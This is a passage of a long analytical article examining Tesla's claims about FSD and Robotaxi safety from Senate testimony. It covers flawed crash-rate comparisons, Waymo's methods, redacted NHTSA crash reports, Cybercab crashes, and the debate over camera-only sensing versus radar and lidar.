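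The automatic reporting system can also miss severe crashes, because the impact may destroy the equipment that sends the car's data over a mobile network. Koopman wrote that he knew of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had never received data. He added that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's crash reporting, so any rate based on the company's counts was suspect until that investigation ended.

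If Tesla had missed 20 of the worst crashes, there would be 735 major collisions instead of 715, and the average distance between them would drop only from 5.1 million miles to about 5.0 million. But Moravy's argument was mainly about deaths, which the worst crashes are most likely to cause. Tesla's report has no separate figure for deaths. The company says its cars' automatic reports do not record whether anyone died. Koopman found this unconvincing, since Tesla must report known deaths to NHTSA and could draw on lawsuits and the claims records of its own insurance business.

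At least one error works against Tesla. The company cites a federal estimate that 60 per cent of property-damage crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Any tow-away crashes among them are missing from the US average, which makes American drivers look safer than they are. The effect is probably smaller than those percentages suggest, because a crash that disables a car is harder to leave unreported.

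Ten of the 11 researchers told Reuters that Tesla's statistics amounted to misleading marketing, not a serious investigation of safety. Benedetti warned that his result did not mean FSD was three times safer than the average driver, because he had corrected only one of several flaws. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. In its published safety report, Tesla accepts that its assumptions may skew the US average in either direction, but calls the benefit "clear and undeniable" based on the comparison with manually driven Teslas. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that cars on FSD Supervised have fewer collisions, but it does not support the figure of seven.

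### How Waymo makes its comparison

Waymo counts a particular outcome, such as a crash in which an airbag deploys, in the same way for its own cars and for human drivers. It compares its cars with human drivers in the cities where it operates, and adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood its cars pass through. This method avoids the two largest problems in Tesla's comparison, which sets airbag deployments against crashes that required a tow truck and uses a national average for cars driven on a different mix of roads. Waymo publishes its methods in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers, according to Reuters.

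Besides the tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes, Peña told the committee that Waymo had 12 times fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers did. It also had five times fewer airbag crashes and five times fewer crashes that caused injuries of any severity. The airbag result is the best comparison for Tesla's claim about major collisions, and Waymo achieved it with no human in the car to prevent mistakes.

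The tenfold claim, which covers 127 million driverless miles, is less certain than the fivefold ones. Serious injuries are rarer than airbag deployments, so there are fewer events to compare, and Waymo did the calculation itself. The distance is also too short to draw firm conclusions about deaths. At the 2023 national rate of roughly 40,900 deaths in about 3.3 trillion miles, human drivers would average between one and two deaths over 127 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of a tenfold reduction in deaths.

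The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road safety research group, published an outside check in July 2026. Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from crash reports from 2021 to 2024, then estimated which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

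A reduction of 81 per cent means about one-fifth as many, close to Waymo's own figure for injuries. The study did not report a separate figure for serious injuries, so it doesn't test the tenfold claim. It was also small, with 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, and the results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where it had driven relatively little, the rate was 4 per cent higher. Like everyone else, IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. It could not calculate rates for other driverless car companies because they don't publish their mileage.

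The age of human drivers' cars may also affect Waymo's comparison, since some drivers in Phoenix and Los Angeles own old vehicles. Peña's statement partly addresses this by citing a study Waymo did with Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles, more than the study Farrah cited. It compared Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles, including those with driver assistance, and estimated 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo.

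### The senators' letter to NHTSA

When Reuters asked about Tesla's safety claims, NHTSA referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment. Markey and another Democratic senator, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, thought NHTSA should take responsibility, and on 16 June 2026 they wrote to its head, Jonathan Morrison (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

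The letter makes four objections to Tesla's method: the comparison of airbag crashes with tow-aways, the age of the national fleet, the five-second window and the loss of data in severe crashes. The first three come from Reuters and the last mainly from Koopman and Tesla's own caveats, so the letter adds political pressure but no new analysis. It also suggests that Tesla may have chosen the misleading federal figure intentionally, since a better one was available. The evidence for intent is thin, because Tesla disclosed its choice and gave a reason for it, though a bad one.

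The senators asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer, and whether it had requested the data behind them. They also asked what the agency had concluded about the five-second window and lost data, and why it lets Tesla redact its crash reports. They requested written answers by 6 July.

They also proposed widening the crash-reporting order to make companies disclose miles driven, the number of vehicles, road types and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. NHTSA had recently described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a means of comparing companies fairly. Tesla already publishes mileage for FSD, so disclosing mileage alone would not have exposed the flaw in Moravy's figures. Disclosing methods and road types would be more useful in this case.

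### The same figures in Europe

Tesla also used the sevenfold claim to seek approval in Europe. *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* (Landes, 2026) summarised a second Reuters investigation, published in June. A Tesla policy manager, Ivan Komusanac, had told Swedish regulators that cars on FSD went more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. An accompanying slide claimed that the system could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries. To reach these totals, Tesla had to assume that an FSD-equipped Tesla would replace every vehicle in the country, including motorcycles and freight lorries, and that a reduction measured in airbag deployments would apply to deaths.

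The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026 after an 18-month assessment, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. RDW said it had run its own road and track tests, but it did not publish an independent analysis of crash rates. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, wanted Tesla to give its data to a university for verification.

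Tesla gave European officials the misleading sevenfold claim, but its European submission also included a more careful road-by-road comparison with manually driven Teslas. Tesla says that RDW, the Dutch regulator, took part in a months-long audit of the underlying collision data. Moravy gave the Senate the sevenfold claim without the road-by-road comparison.

Since the approval, Tesla has published results from European customers. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) Tesla's July claim that FSD Supervised was 5.2 times safer than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five countries. Away from highways the ratio was 2.8, but this was based on only six collisions, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from a little over one to more than seven. By September, with 102 million kilometres of driving, Tesla's overall figure had fallen to 4.1,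 according to EVWire. France had meanwhile refused to approve the system, citing safety concerns, and Sweden had expressed similar doubts.

### Later editions of Tesla's report

Tesla's headline ratio for the United States has continued to rise, from 7.3 to 8.0 in the February 2026 edition, which gave 5.3 million miles between major collisions on FSD Supervised and a US average of 660,000. More than half of that increase came from Tesla lowering the US average from 699,000 miles. With the old average, the ratio would have been 7.6. By July the FSD figure was 5.5 million miles, while the figure for manually driven Teslas with active safety features remained at 2.2 million. The ratio between these two figures, which is more meaningful, had therefore risen only from about 2.4 in February to 2.5.

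By the autumn Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article critical of the company, argued that Tesla's record was getting worse. Federal crash reports for January to September 2026 showed 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance systems, about 2.7 times as many as in the same months of 2025. Motorhead also noted that non-highway driving had grown from 36 per cent of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 per cent in its October 2026 report.

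Tesla's customers were using the system much more, so more crashes would be expected, but Motorhead maintained that crashes had grown faster than miles. The shift towards city streets could explain some of this. At the 2025 rates for each type of road, it would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7 per cent even if the software had not changed. The federal reports can't be used to tell whether FSD itself became less safe because, as The Next Web pointed out, they do not distinguish it from Autopilot.

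## Whether a supervised record says anything about driverless cars

Even if cars using FSD Supervised did go seven times as far between major collisions, that would not show how safe Robotaxi is, because all of those cars had a human ready to take over. Moravy nevertheless extended the claim to driverless cars, writing straight after the collision figures that fully autonomous vehicles "will only further these compelling safety statistics".

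He relied on the two systems' shared origin and on the more than 6.5 billion miles of driving that Tesla used to train FSD Unsupervised. These facts about how Tesla built the driverless software are reasons to think it might be good, but they don't show how often it crashes.

### How supervised driving trains the software

Moravy called Tesla's software an "end-to end neural network". An end-to-end network is a single trained system that turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers used to divide this job among separate programs. One found the cars and lane markings, another predicted where everything would move, and a third chose a path, often using rules that people had written.

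Companies usually start training such a network on recorded clips of people driving. The network predicts what the driver did next, and a training program compares the prediction with what the driver did and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough clips, the network brakes for red lights because the drivers in the clips did, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

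However, good drivers rarely drift towards a kerb, so a network trained only on clips of good driving has few examples of how to recover from a drift. If a small error by the network causes the car to drift, its next prediction may be worse, and the error can grow. FSD Supervised helps to provide these examples. When a driver takes over, the car can record both the trouble the software got into and how the driver got out of it. Tesla can then retrain the network on these clips and send the new version to customers' cars over the air.

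A large fleet is an advantage because it encounters more rare events. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 650 times in 6.5 billion miles. Most of those miles are uneventful, though, and Tesla is unlikely to have trained the network on video of all of them. The 6.5 billion miles are probably the distance customers had driven with FSD on, since the figure is close to the 6.4 billion that Koopman gave in November 2025 for all driving on FSD.

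More data also doesn't guarantee a safer car. Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles are about 3 per cent of Tesla's total, yet Waymo has a much stronger driverless record. Only testing can show whether training has worked, and the supervised fleet tests the software only in combination with a driver.

### The driver's share of the record

Imagine two versions of the software, A and B, with invented numbers. Each drives 10 million miles with a human supervising.

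| | Software A | Software B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that would cause a major collision if nobody stepped in | 4 | 100 |
| Errors the driver catches | 2 | 98 |
| Major collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Miles per major collision, with the driver | 5 million | 5 million |
| Miles per major collision, without the driver | 2.5 million | 100,000 |

With a driver, A and B both go roughly 5.1 million miles between major collisions, the figure Moravy reported. Without a driver, A would go more than three times as far between major collisions as the US average, which Tesla puts at 699,000 miles. B would have major collisions seven times as often as that average.

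By the same arithmetic, Tesla's real figure means that the software alone is worse than the US average Tesla used if drivers catch more than about 86 per cent of the errors that would otherwise end in a major collision. This break-even point assumes that every collision is a software error the driver missed. Other road users cause many collisions that neither the software nor the driver could prevent, so the true break-even point is somewhat higher. An attentive driver might well still reach it, and accounting for the defects in Tesla's statistics would lower it again.

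Tesla has much of the information needed to estimate how much the drivers contribute to safety, because its cars can record takeovers. Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger, such as when a driver wants a different lane. But Tesla could replay the others in simulation to estimate how many would have ended in a crash. Moravy gave the committee no figures on takeovers.

The share of errors that drivers catch can also change over time. If B improved and made 50 dangerous errors instead of 100, but its drivers grew complacent and caught 48 of them, or 96 per cent instead of 98, there would still be two collisions. The supervised record would be unchanged even though the software had become twice as safe. If the software stayed the same while drivers became more careful, the record would improve without any progress towards driverless operation.

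Removing the driver would in itself improve the record only if drivers cause more collisions than they prevent, and Moravy offered no evidence that they do. Tesla could point out that drivers do cause some crashes. For example, a driver might grab the wheel in alarm and swerve into another lane, and Tesla could count the resulting crash against FSD. A driverless car can't have this kind of crash.

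The claim can still be true if FSD Unsupervised drives much better than FSD Supervised, or if Tesla uses it only on easier roads. Motorhead describes the Robotaxi software as a modified and presumably safer version of FSD, and Tesla restricts it to selected areas. But the more the two systems differ, the less the supervised statistics apply to Robotaxi, and Tesla then has to rely on Robotaxi's own record.

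### Robotaxi crashes with a safety monitor on board

When Moravy testified, that record was short and almost impossible to interpret. According to Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, NHTSA had reports of nine Robotaxi crashes in Austin between July and November 2025. By mid-February, Tesla had reported five more from December and January, bringing the total to 14. A safety monitor was in the car each time.

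According to Fortune, the fleet had covered about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. Dividing 800,000 by those 14 crashes gives the estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla puts the US average at one minor collision every 229,000 miles, four times as far, which is why headlines called Robotaxi four times worse than human drivers.

The critics' comparison has the same kind of fault as Tesla's own. The crash-reporting order covers gentle scrapes, but Tesla's definition of a minor collision leaves them out. Some of Robotaxi's 14 crashes were too slight to count in Tesla's average, so comparing the two made Robotaxi look worse than it was.

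The mileage is also doubtful. Tesla North reported just over 600,000 paid miles in late January, which would mean a crash every 43,000 miles. But paid miles exclude the distance cars drive empty between customers, and several of the crashes happened on such trips. Including those miles would lower the crash rate.

### What the redacted descriptions concealed

Companies that report a crash to NHTSA describe what happened, but they can ask the agency to withhold the description as confidential business information. Tesla did this for every Robotaxi crash. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, it was the only operator of automated cars to do so, while Waymo, Zoox and others published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that disclosure would harm it financially because competitors could use the descriptions to judge its progress.

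At the time of the hearing, a senator could learn that a Robotaxi had hit a fixed object at 8 mph, but not what the object was or who had been driving. In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions of all its Robotaxi reports with the descriptions visible. They covered 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a monitor on board. Tesla's descriptions make it possible to sort the crashes roughly by cause.

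| What happened | Crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | Five hit it from behind; the others were a reversing car, a pedicab and a city bus |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 | The car braked and swerved but still touched the dog, which ran off |
| The Tesla hit something while its software was driving | 6 | A chain, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole, a parked tow truck, and a kerb twice |
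| The Tesla hit something while a remote worker was driving | 2 | A metal fence and a construction barricade |

More than half the crashes were therefore not caused by the Tesla, and the redacted evidence mostly helped the company. Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy for months, acknowledged this. The worst injury was to a monitor who reported pain and sought medical attention after an SUV rear-ended the Tesla, which was creeping forward at 2 mph while giving way. The SUV driver was probably legally at fault, though a car that moved more decisively might not have been in the way.

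The six crashes under software control all happened by the end of January and injured nobody. In the fastest, at 18 mph, a mirror clipped the hitch of a trailer sticking out into the street. Whether one of the six should count is arguable, because uneven pavement had punctured a tyre before the car touched the kerb. On the available mileage figures, the software hit something about once every 100,000 to 130,000 paid miles. There is no good human rate to compare this with, because drivers don't report minor contact, such as scraping a kerb while parking, to a federal agency.

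The low speeds are reassuring, but every car had a monitor who could intervene. Like the FSD Supervised record, this one shows how software and a human performed together. It also relies on Tesla's own account of what happened.

Tesla has continued to publish descriptions of its newer Robotaxi crashes, but it still redacts descriptions of crashes involving the driver assistance systems it sells to customers. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported in October on a redacted filing about a car that had crossed a highway median and killed a man. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same kind of redaction the following month.

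Tesla's continued redactions in the supervised fleet's crash reports matter for Moravy's argument because he presented that fleet's safety record to the Senate. The redacted descriptions might show whether a driver had taken over just before a crash or had failed to. That information wouldn't reveal the share of errors that drivers catch, since a successful takeover produces no crash report, but it would help explain the errors they miss.

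### "Zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles

Tesla began giving rides without monitors on 22 January 2026. Six months later, on its second-quarter earnings call, its head of AI said that the unsupervised fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Moravy's testimony had lacked this kind of evidence, which came from cars where nobody on board could correct the software.

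On the most favourable reading, the fleet had no major collisions. At the US average Tesla gives, one major collision per 699,000 miles, human drivers would have about 0.5 over the same distance and a 58 per cent chance of having none. If the driverless cars were as safe as Tesla says FSD Supervised is, with 5.1 million miles between major collisions, the chance of none would be 93 per cent. A clean record is likely in either case, so it does little to show whether the cars are that safe or only as safe as human drivers.

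Driving 380,000 miles without a major collision is evidence that the software is not very dangerous. Version B in the invented example, which has a major collision every 100,000 miles, would have only about a 2 per cent chance of doing so. But software with a major collision every 127,000 miles would have a 5 per cent chance. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with anything from excellent software to software more than five times as dangerous as the average driver.

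By the same reasoning, Tesla would need about 2.1 million miles without a major collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better than the US average of one every 699,000 miles. If collisions happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of driving *d* miles without one is e^(−*d*/*m*), where *m* is the average distance between collisions. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *d* is about three times *m*. One major collision would raise the requirement to about 3.3 million miles.

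Moravy predicted that Tesla's driverless cars would do better than the supervised record of one major collision per 5.1 million miles. To show that they do, Tesla would need them to drive more than 15 million miles without a major collision.

The threshold also depends on the average chosen. Using Tesla's own US figure for non-highway roads, 505,000 miles, would reduce it to 1.5 million miles. Correcting the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes would raise it to about 6.3 million. The fleet was well short of all these thresholds in July 2026.

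Minor collisions are more frequent, so they can provide useful evidence sooner. At Tesla's US rate for human drivers, 380,000 miles would bring about 1.7 minor collisions, with a 19 per cent chance of none. Even a record with no minor collisions would have been modest evidence in Tesla's favour, and Tesla claimed only that no incident had been notable.

### What "notable" left out

The crash-reporting order has no "notable" category. Motorhead counts three crashes involving driverless cars in each of May, June and July, so at least six had happened before the earnings call. Two days before the call, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described four newly filed crashes from May and June.

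The Tesla was responsible for two of those. In Dallas, a car turned into a car park entrance at 5 mph and hit a metal chain across it, as another had in Austin eight months earlier. In Houston, a remote worker drove a stuck car into a tree stump. The other two were in Austin, where a construction truck and an SUV each reversed into a Tesla.

The crash with the SUV is harder to dismiss than the 2 mph collision with a tree stump, which can fairly be called unremarkable. A passenger was on board, and the Tesla needed a tow. If the police had recorded a crash like this between two ordinary drivers, it could have counted as major in Tesla's US average, which includes tow-away crashes.

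Tesla wrote in its description that its car had stopped before the SUV reversed into it, but elsewhere in the same report it listed the car as "Backing". One of the entries must be wrong, and if it is the description, the Tesla may share the blame.

Tesla may have excluded crashes that other people caused, crashes without injuries, or crashes in which a remote worker was driving. Each exclusion is defensible, but each changes what is being measured. A rear-end collision is weak evidence about the software if the Tesla was waiting at a red light, yet Tesla includes such crashes when it calculates rates for FSD Supervised. To compare the two systems, it would have to include them for Robotaxi as well.

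Some serious incidents, such as Waymo's school bus violations, are not crashes. Tesla's statement would have been more useful if it had given the number of reported crashes and the speed and injuries in each. That might have helped the company, since the only injury in driverless service that Motorhead mentions happened later.

### The Cybercab's first crashes

Tesla designed the Cybercab as a driverless taxi, with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the notice of an inquiry the agency opened that day into how Tesla had certified the car.

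By mid-November, NHTSA had eight reports of Cybercab crashes, only four of them in driverless service. In the other four, the car had a test driver and Tesla's driver assistance was on, according to an Electrek extract in AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026). Those four belong with the supervised record, so the total of eight doesn't measure how safe the driverless cars are.

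None of the driverless crashes was at more than 5 mph. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes two incidents in which another vehicle hit the Cybercab, one of them from behind. In two others, a Cybercab hit a pothole, and one drove across a pavement and down off the kerb. The last is the most worrying, even at 3 mph, because people on a pavement expect to be safe from cars.

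The test-driver crashes happened in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. In the Philadelphia crash, a Cybercab hit a car at 53 mph on a highway. A photograph of another Cybercab in that city with its door panel torn off spread online in October, but Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that nobody knew who was at fault.

Accounts of the injuries conflict. Loynds says a 5 mph crash in Austin led to hospital treatment, but does not make clear whether the car was driverless. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish summary of the same Electrek report, says both injury crashes happened in higher-speed tests with a driver. One of those crashes was in Austin, so the two accounts may describe the same event and disagree only about its speed.

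These reports can't give a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage, but the speeds show how limited the driverless test has been. In July, Electrek noted that Tesla had yet to use faster roads without a supervisor in the car. A fleet that stays on slow streets will have few severe crashes, however well or badly its software would perform at 60 mph. Moravy's supervised figures come mostly from highways, and the driverless record doesn't yet show how the software performs there.

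### The record to the end of September

The latest filings bring the Robotaxi total to 43 crashes, according to Motorhead. Monitors were on board in 19 of them, and the cars in the other 24 were driverless. These figures probably include some or all of the driverless Cybercab crashes, so adding the Cybercab crashes to them would probably count some crashes twice.

Motorhead argues that the driverless record is getting worse, because crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. But the fleet was also driving much more. On 22 July, Tesla claimed just over 380,000 driverless miles, and Motorhead gives a total of nearly 2 million by the end of September.

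By the July call, the driverless cars had been in six to nine crashes, or one every 42,000 to 63,000 miles. Over the next 1.6 million miles they were in 15 to 18, or one every 89,000 to 107,000 miles. The crash rate fell on these figures, whereas Motorhead concluded that it rose. Chance could explain part of the change because the early numbers are small, and late reports could still add to the September count. Tesla may also have expanded into easier areas.

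One of the new crashes in August or September led to hospital treatment. It was probably the crash listed in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. In that crash, in Dallas in September, a Tesla with two riders drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph, and one rider later said they had sought medical care. In August, a Robotaxi surrounded by bollards pushed through them to get out, according to Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026).

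Nearly 2 million miles is far more informative than 380,000. At the US rate Tesla uses, human drivers would have about 2.8 major collisions over that distance. If none of the 24 driverless crashes set off an airbag, Tesla was just short of the 2.1 million miles needed to show that its cars do better than that rate, at least on the slower roads they use. It would still be far short of the 6.3 million miles needed under the corrected US average, and further from the 15 million that would test Moravy's prediction.

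Deaths, his main subject, are much rarer. At the 2023 national rate of about one death per 81 million miles, Tesla would need roughly 240 million driverless miles without a death to show an improvement, around 120 times what its fleet had driven.

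## Cameras alone and the meaning of redundancy

Robotaxi's first 2 million driverless miles probably included little thick fog or blowing dust, so no one can tell from its crash record whether Tesla's cars have the right sensors for those conditions. Senator Ben Ray Luján raised the choice of sensors at the hearing. Tesla's software relies on cameras alone, while Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

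Luján first asked Peña what redundancy is for. Peña said engineers have to plan for the unexpected, so that a backup lets the car continue safely if one system malfunctions. Luján then asked Moravy why Tesla had limited its redundancy by removing radar. "Our human roads are designed to be operated by pure vision," Moravy replied, according to Molla. He denied that Tesla lacked redundancy, saying its cars have nine cameras, each "independently wired to our central control".

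Luján also asked whether Moravy agreed with Musk that lidar and radar reduce safety. Moravy didn't say, but answered that Tesla could "solve all of the self-driving needs with vision alone". This is a weaker claim than Musk's, because cameras could be good enough for driving even if adding radar would make the car safer.

### How each sensor measures distance

A camera focuses light onto a grid of pixels, which record brightness and colour. Neither radar nor lidar can tell a red traffic light from a green one, so every driverless car needs cameras. But a pixel records the direction the light came from, not how far it travelled, so software has to work out the distance.

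The simplest method uses apparent size. If an object's real width is *W*, its width in the image is *w* pixels and the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, its distance is *fW*/*w*. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide that spans 36 pixels is 50 metres away. A lorry 2.5 metres wide would span the same 36 pixels from 69 metres, so software that mistakes one for the other misjudges the distance by about 19 metres. Misjudging the car's width in the image by just one pixel shifts the estimate by about 1.4 metres when the car is 50 metres away, and by nearly 6 metres when it is 100 metres away.

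A neural network learns to combine this cue with others. Engineers train it on images for which they already know the distances, perhaps because a test car also carried a lidar. The network can then use where a car's tyres meet the road, how fast an object grows from one frame to the next, and the differences between overlapping camera views. An end-to-end network like Tesla's need not output distance separately, but it still needs equivalent information to brake at the right moment.

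All these cues depend on visible edges and textures. Fog and glare obscure them, yet the network still produces an output. Unless it also reliably measures its own uncertainty, the car may continue as if the road were clear.

Radar sends out radio waves and times their return. It also measures the change in their frequency, which gives an object's relative speed directly. Radio waves pass through fog and dust with little loss, and sun glare does not affect them. Older car radars have low resolution, and many can't reliably distinguish a car stopped in the lane from a bridge or sign above it.

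Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. A pulse returns from an object 50 metres away in a third of a millionth of a second. By sending pulses in many directions, the sensor builds a detailed three-dimensional map, by day or night. But fog and dust scatter laser light too, so radar is usually the more useful addition in those conditions.

### Why nine cameras can fail together

Engineers can create redundancy by duplicating a component or by adding a different kind of component that does the same job. A duplicate protects well against faults that affect one unit at a time, such as a broken wire, but poorly against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate components.

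If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 trips and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same trip once in a million. But if 5 per cent of failures affect both sensors, the shared failures alone occur once in 20,000 trips, 50 times as often. Reliability engineers write the chance of losing both as *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)², where *p* is the chance that one sensor fails and *β* is the share of failures that affect both. In this example, the second term adds less than one failure in a million trips, so the total is still about one in 20,000.

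Adding more cameras barely helps when most joint failures have a shared cause. Nine independent cameras would almost never all fail on the same trip, but if the shared event disables all nine, the car still loses them once in 20,000 trips. Replacing the second camera with a radar could help much more. If only 0.5 per cent of failures struck both the camera and the radar, the pair would fail together about once in 170,000 trips.

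These percentages are invented, but they show why Moravy's emphasis on separate wiring answered only part of Luján's question. The table compares what Tesla's arrangement covers with what radar would add.

| Event | Do nine separately wired cameras cover it? | Would adding radar help? |
|---|---|---|
| One camera or its wire fails | Yes, if another camera has the same view | Partly: radar can detect a car ahead, but not a red light |
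| Mud covers one lens | Yes, if another camera has the same view | Partly, for the same reason |
| Low sun shines from straight ahead | No: all the forward cameras face it | Yes, for vehicles ahead |
| The car enters thick fog or dust | No | Yes, for vehicles ahead |
| The network misreads an unusual object | Not reliably: the same network interprets all the images | Perhaps, if the object reflects radio waves well |
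| The central computer fails | No | No |

Even the first two rows depend on where the cameras point, since a rear camera can't replace a front one. The count of nine is also approximate. Moravy had said earlier in the hearing, in response to a question about privacy, that Tesla's cars had "only eight or nine" cameras, according to *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*. Peña said Waymo's had about 29, including some inside the car.

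Moravy was right that Tesla has redundancy in the sense of duplication, and Peña's definition did not require the backup to be a different kind of sensor. Tesla may also protect the central computer in ways Moravy didn't mention. But Luján had asked about removing radar, and extra cameras are a poor substitute for radar in fog.

### Tesla's reasons for dropping radar

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would drop the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report. It removed ultrasonic parking sensors the following year. Tesla has defended relying on cameras partly because they are cheap and it can put the same set in every car it sells.

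Selling the same hardware in millions of cars also helps with training. A network can learn to use radar or lidar only from data recorded with that sensor, so the cars that collect training data need it too. Fitting lidar to every customer's car would have been expensive when Tesla made its choice, and fitting it to a few thousand would have produced far fewer examples of rare events.

Luján's question alluded to another of Musk's reasons, that the ambiguity when sensors disagree is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina, reports this argument. It also says that Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but gave it up because it added more noise than useful information.

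This argument has some merit. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and each report a false obstacle on one clear stretch of road in 1,000. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, and their errors are independent, it will miss one obstacle in a million. But it will brake unnecessarily about twice as often as a car with one sensor, and sudden braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. If it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it will rarely brake unnecessarily but will miss nearly twice as many obstacles as a car with one sensor.

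Engineers can avoid choosing between those two rules by giving radar more weight in fog and cameras more weight at traffic lights, or by having the car slow down gently while it gathers more information. A disagreement between different kinds of sensor can also reveal that one has failed, a check that isn't available in a car with only one kind. Waymo's safety record shows that a company can combine several kinds of sensor without conflicts between them making the car dangerous.

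Musk may not always have held the stronger view. 凤凰网科技 reports that he once wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. It also reports that Tesla engineers had warned him that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. These accounts are second-hand, but if the message is genuine, he was objecting then to the radars on sale, not to the idea of adding one.

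Better and cheaper sensors have since become available. 凤凰网科技 describes high-resolution imaging radar as widespread, and 试驾备忘录 says lidar costs around 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) in China and that some cars in the 100,000-yuan class now have it. Cost was always a weaker reason to leave sensors out of taxis than out of customers' cars. Even $1,000 of extra sensors would add less than half a cent per mile to a taxi that drives 250,000 miles over its lifetime.

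Moravy relied most on the comparison with human drivers, who use their eyes and follow signs, signals and lane markings designed to be seen. This is good evidence that images contain enough information for ordinary driving, but it doesn't establish whether Tesla's cameras and software can extract that information as well as eyes and a brain do. People also crash in fog and low sun, and a system that only matched human sight would have the same limits, yet Moravy argued that automated driving would be much safer than human driving.

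### False braking after the change

Tesla's removal of radar was a rough public test of the claim about conflicting sensors. If radar had been causing many false alarms, drivers should have noticed less unnecessary braking without it. But complaints to NHTSA about cars slowing suddenly for no reason began to climb in November 2021. By mid-February 2022, the agency had received 314 of these complaints and opened an investigation into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years.

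Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny days with shadows across the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) says some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone. After removing duplicates, it counted about 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla's own records.

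The case also contains good evidence for Tesla, which seems to have greatly reduced the false braking without bringing radar back. NHTSA found no collisions, and Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, and the agency closed the investigation on 29 June without requiring a recall.

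Both trends are imperfect measures of braking problems. Complaints rose when the investigation and a recall were in the news, so some owners may have reported braking they would otherwise have ignored. Owners may also have stopped complaining once they got used to the braking. Still, Tesla's experience gives little support to the idea that removing radar immediately made braking more reliable.

Engineers can reduce false braking for shadows by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes, but the car may then fail to brake for a real vehicle that is hard to see. In a separate investigation into crashes, NHTSA has asked Tesla whether its changes to reduce false braking in poor visibility involved such a trade-off.

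### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

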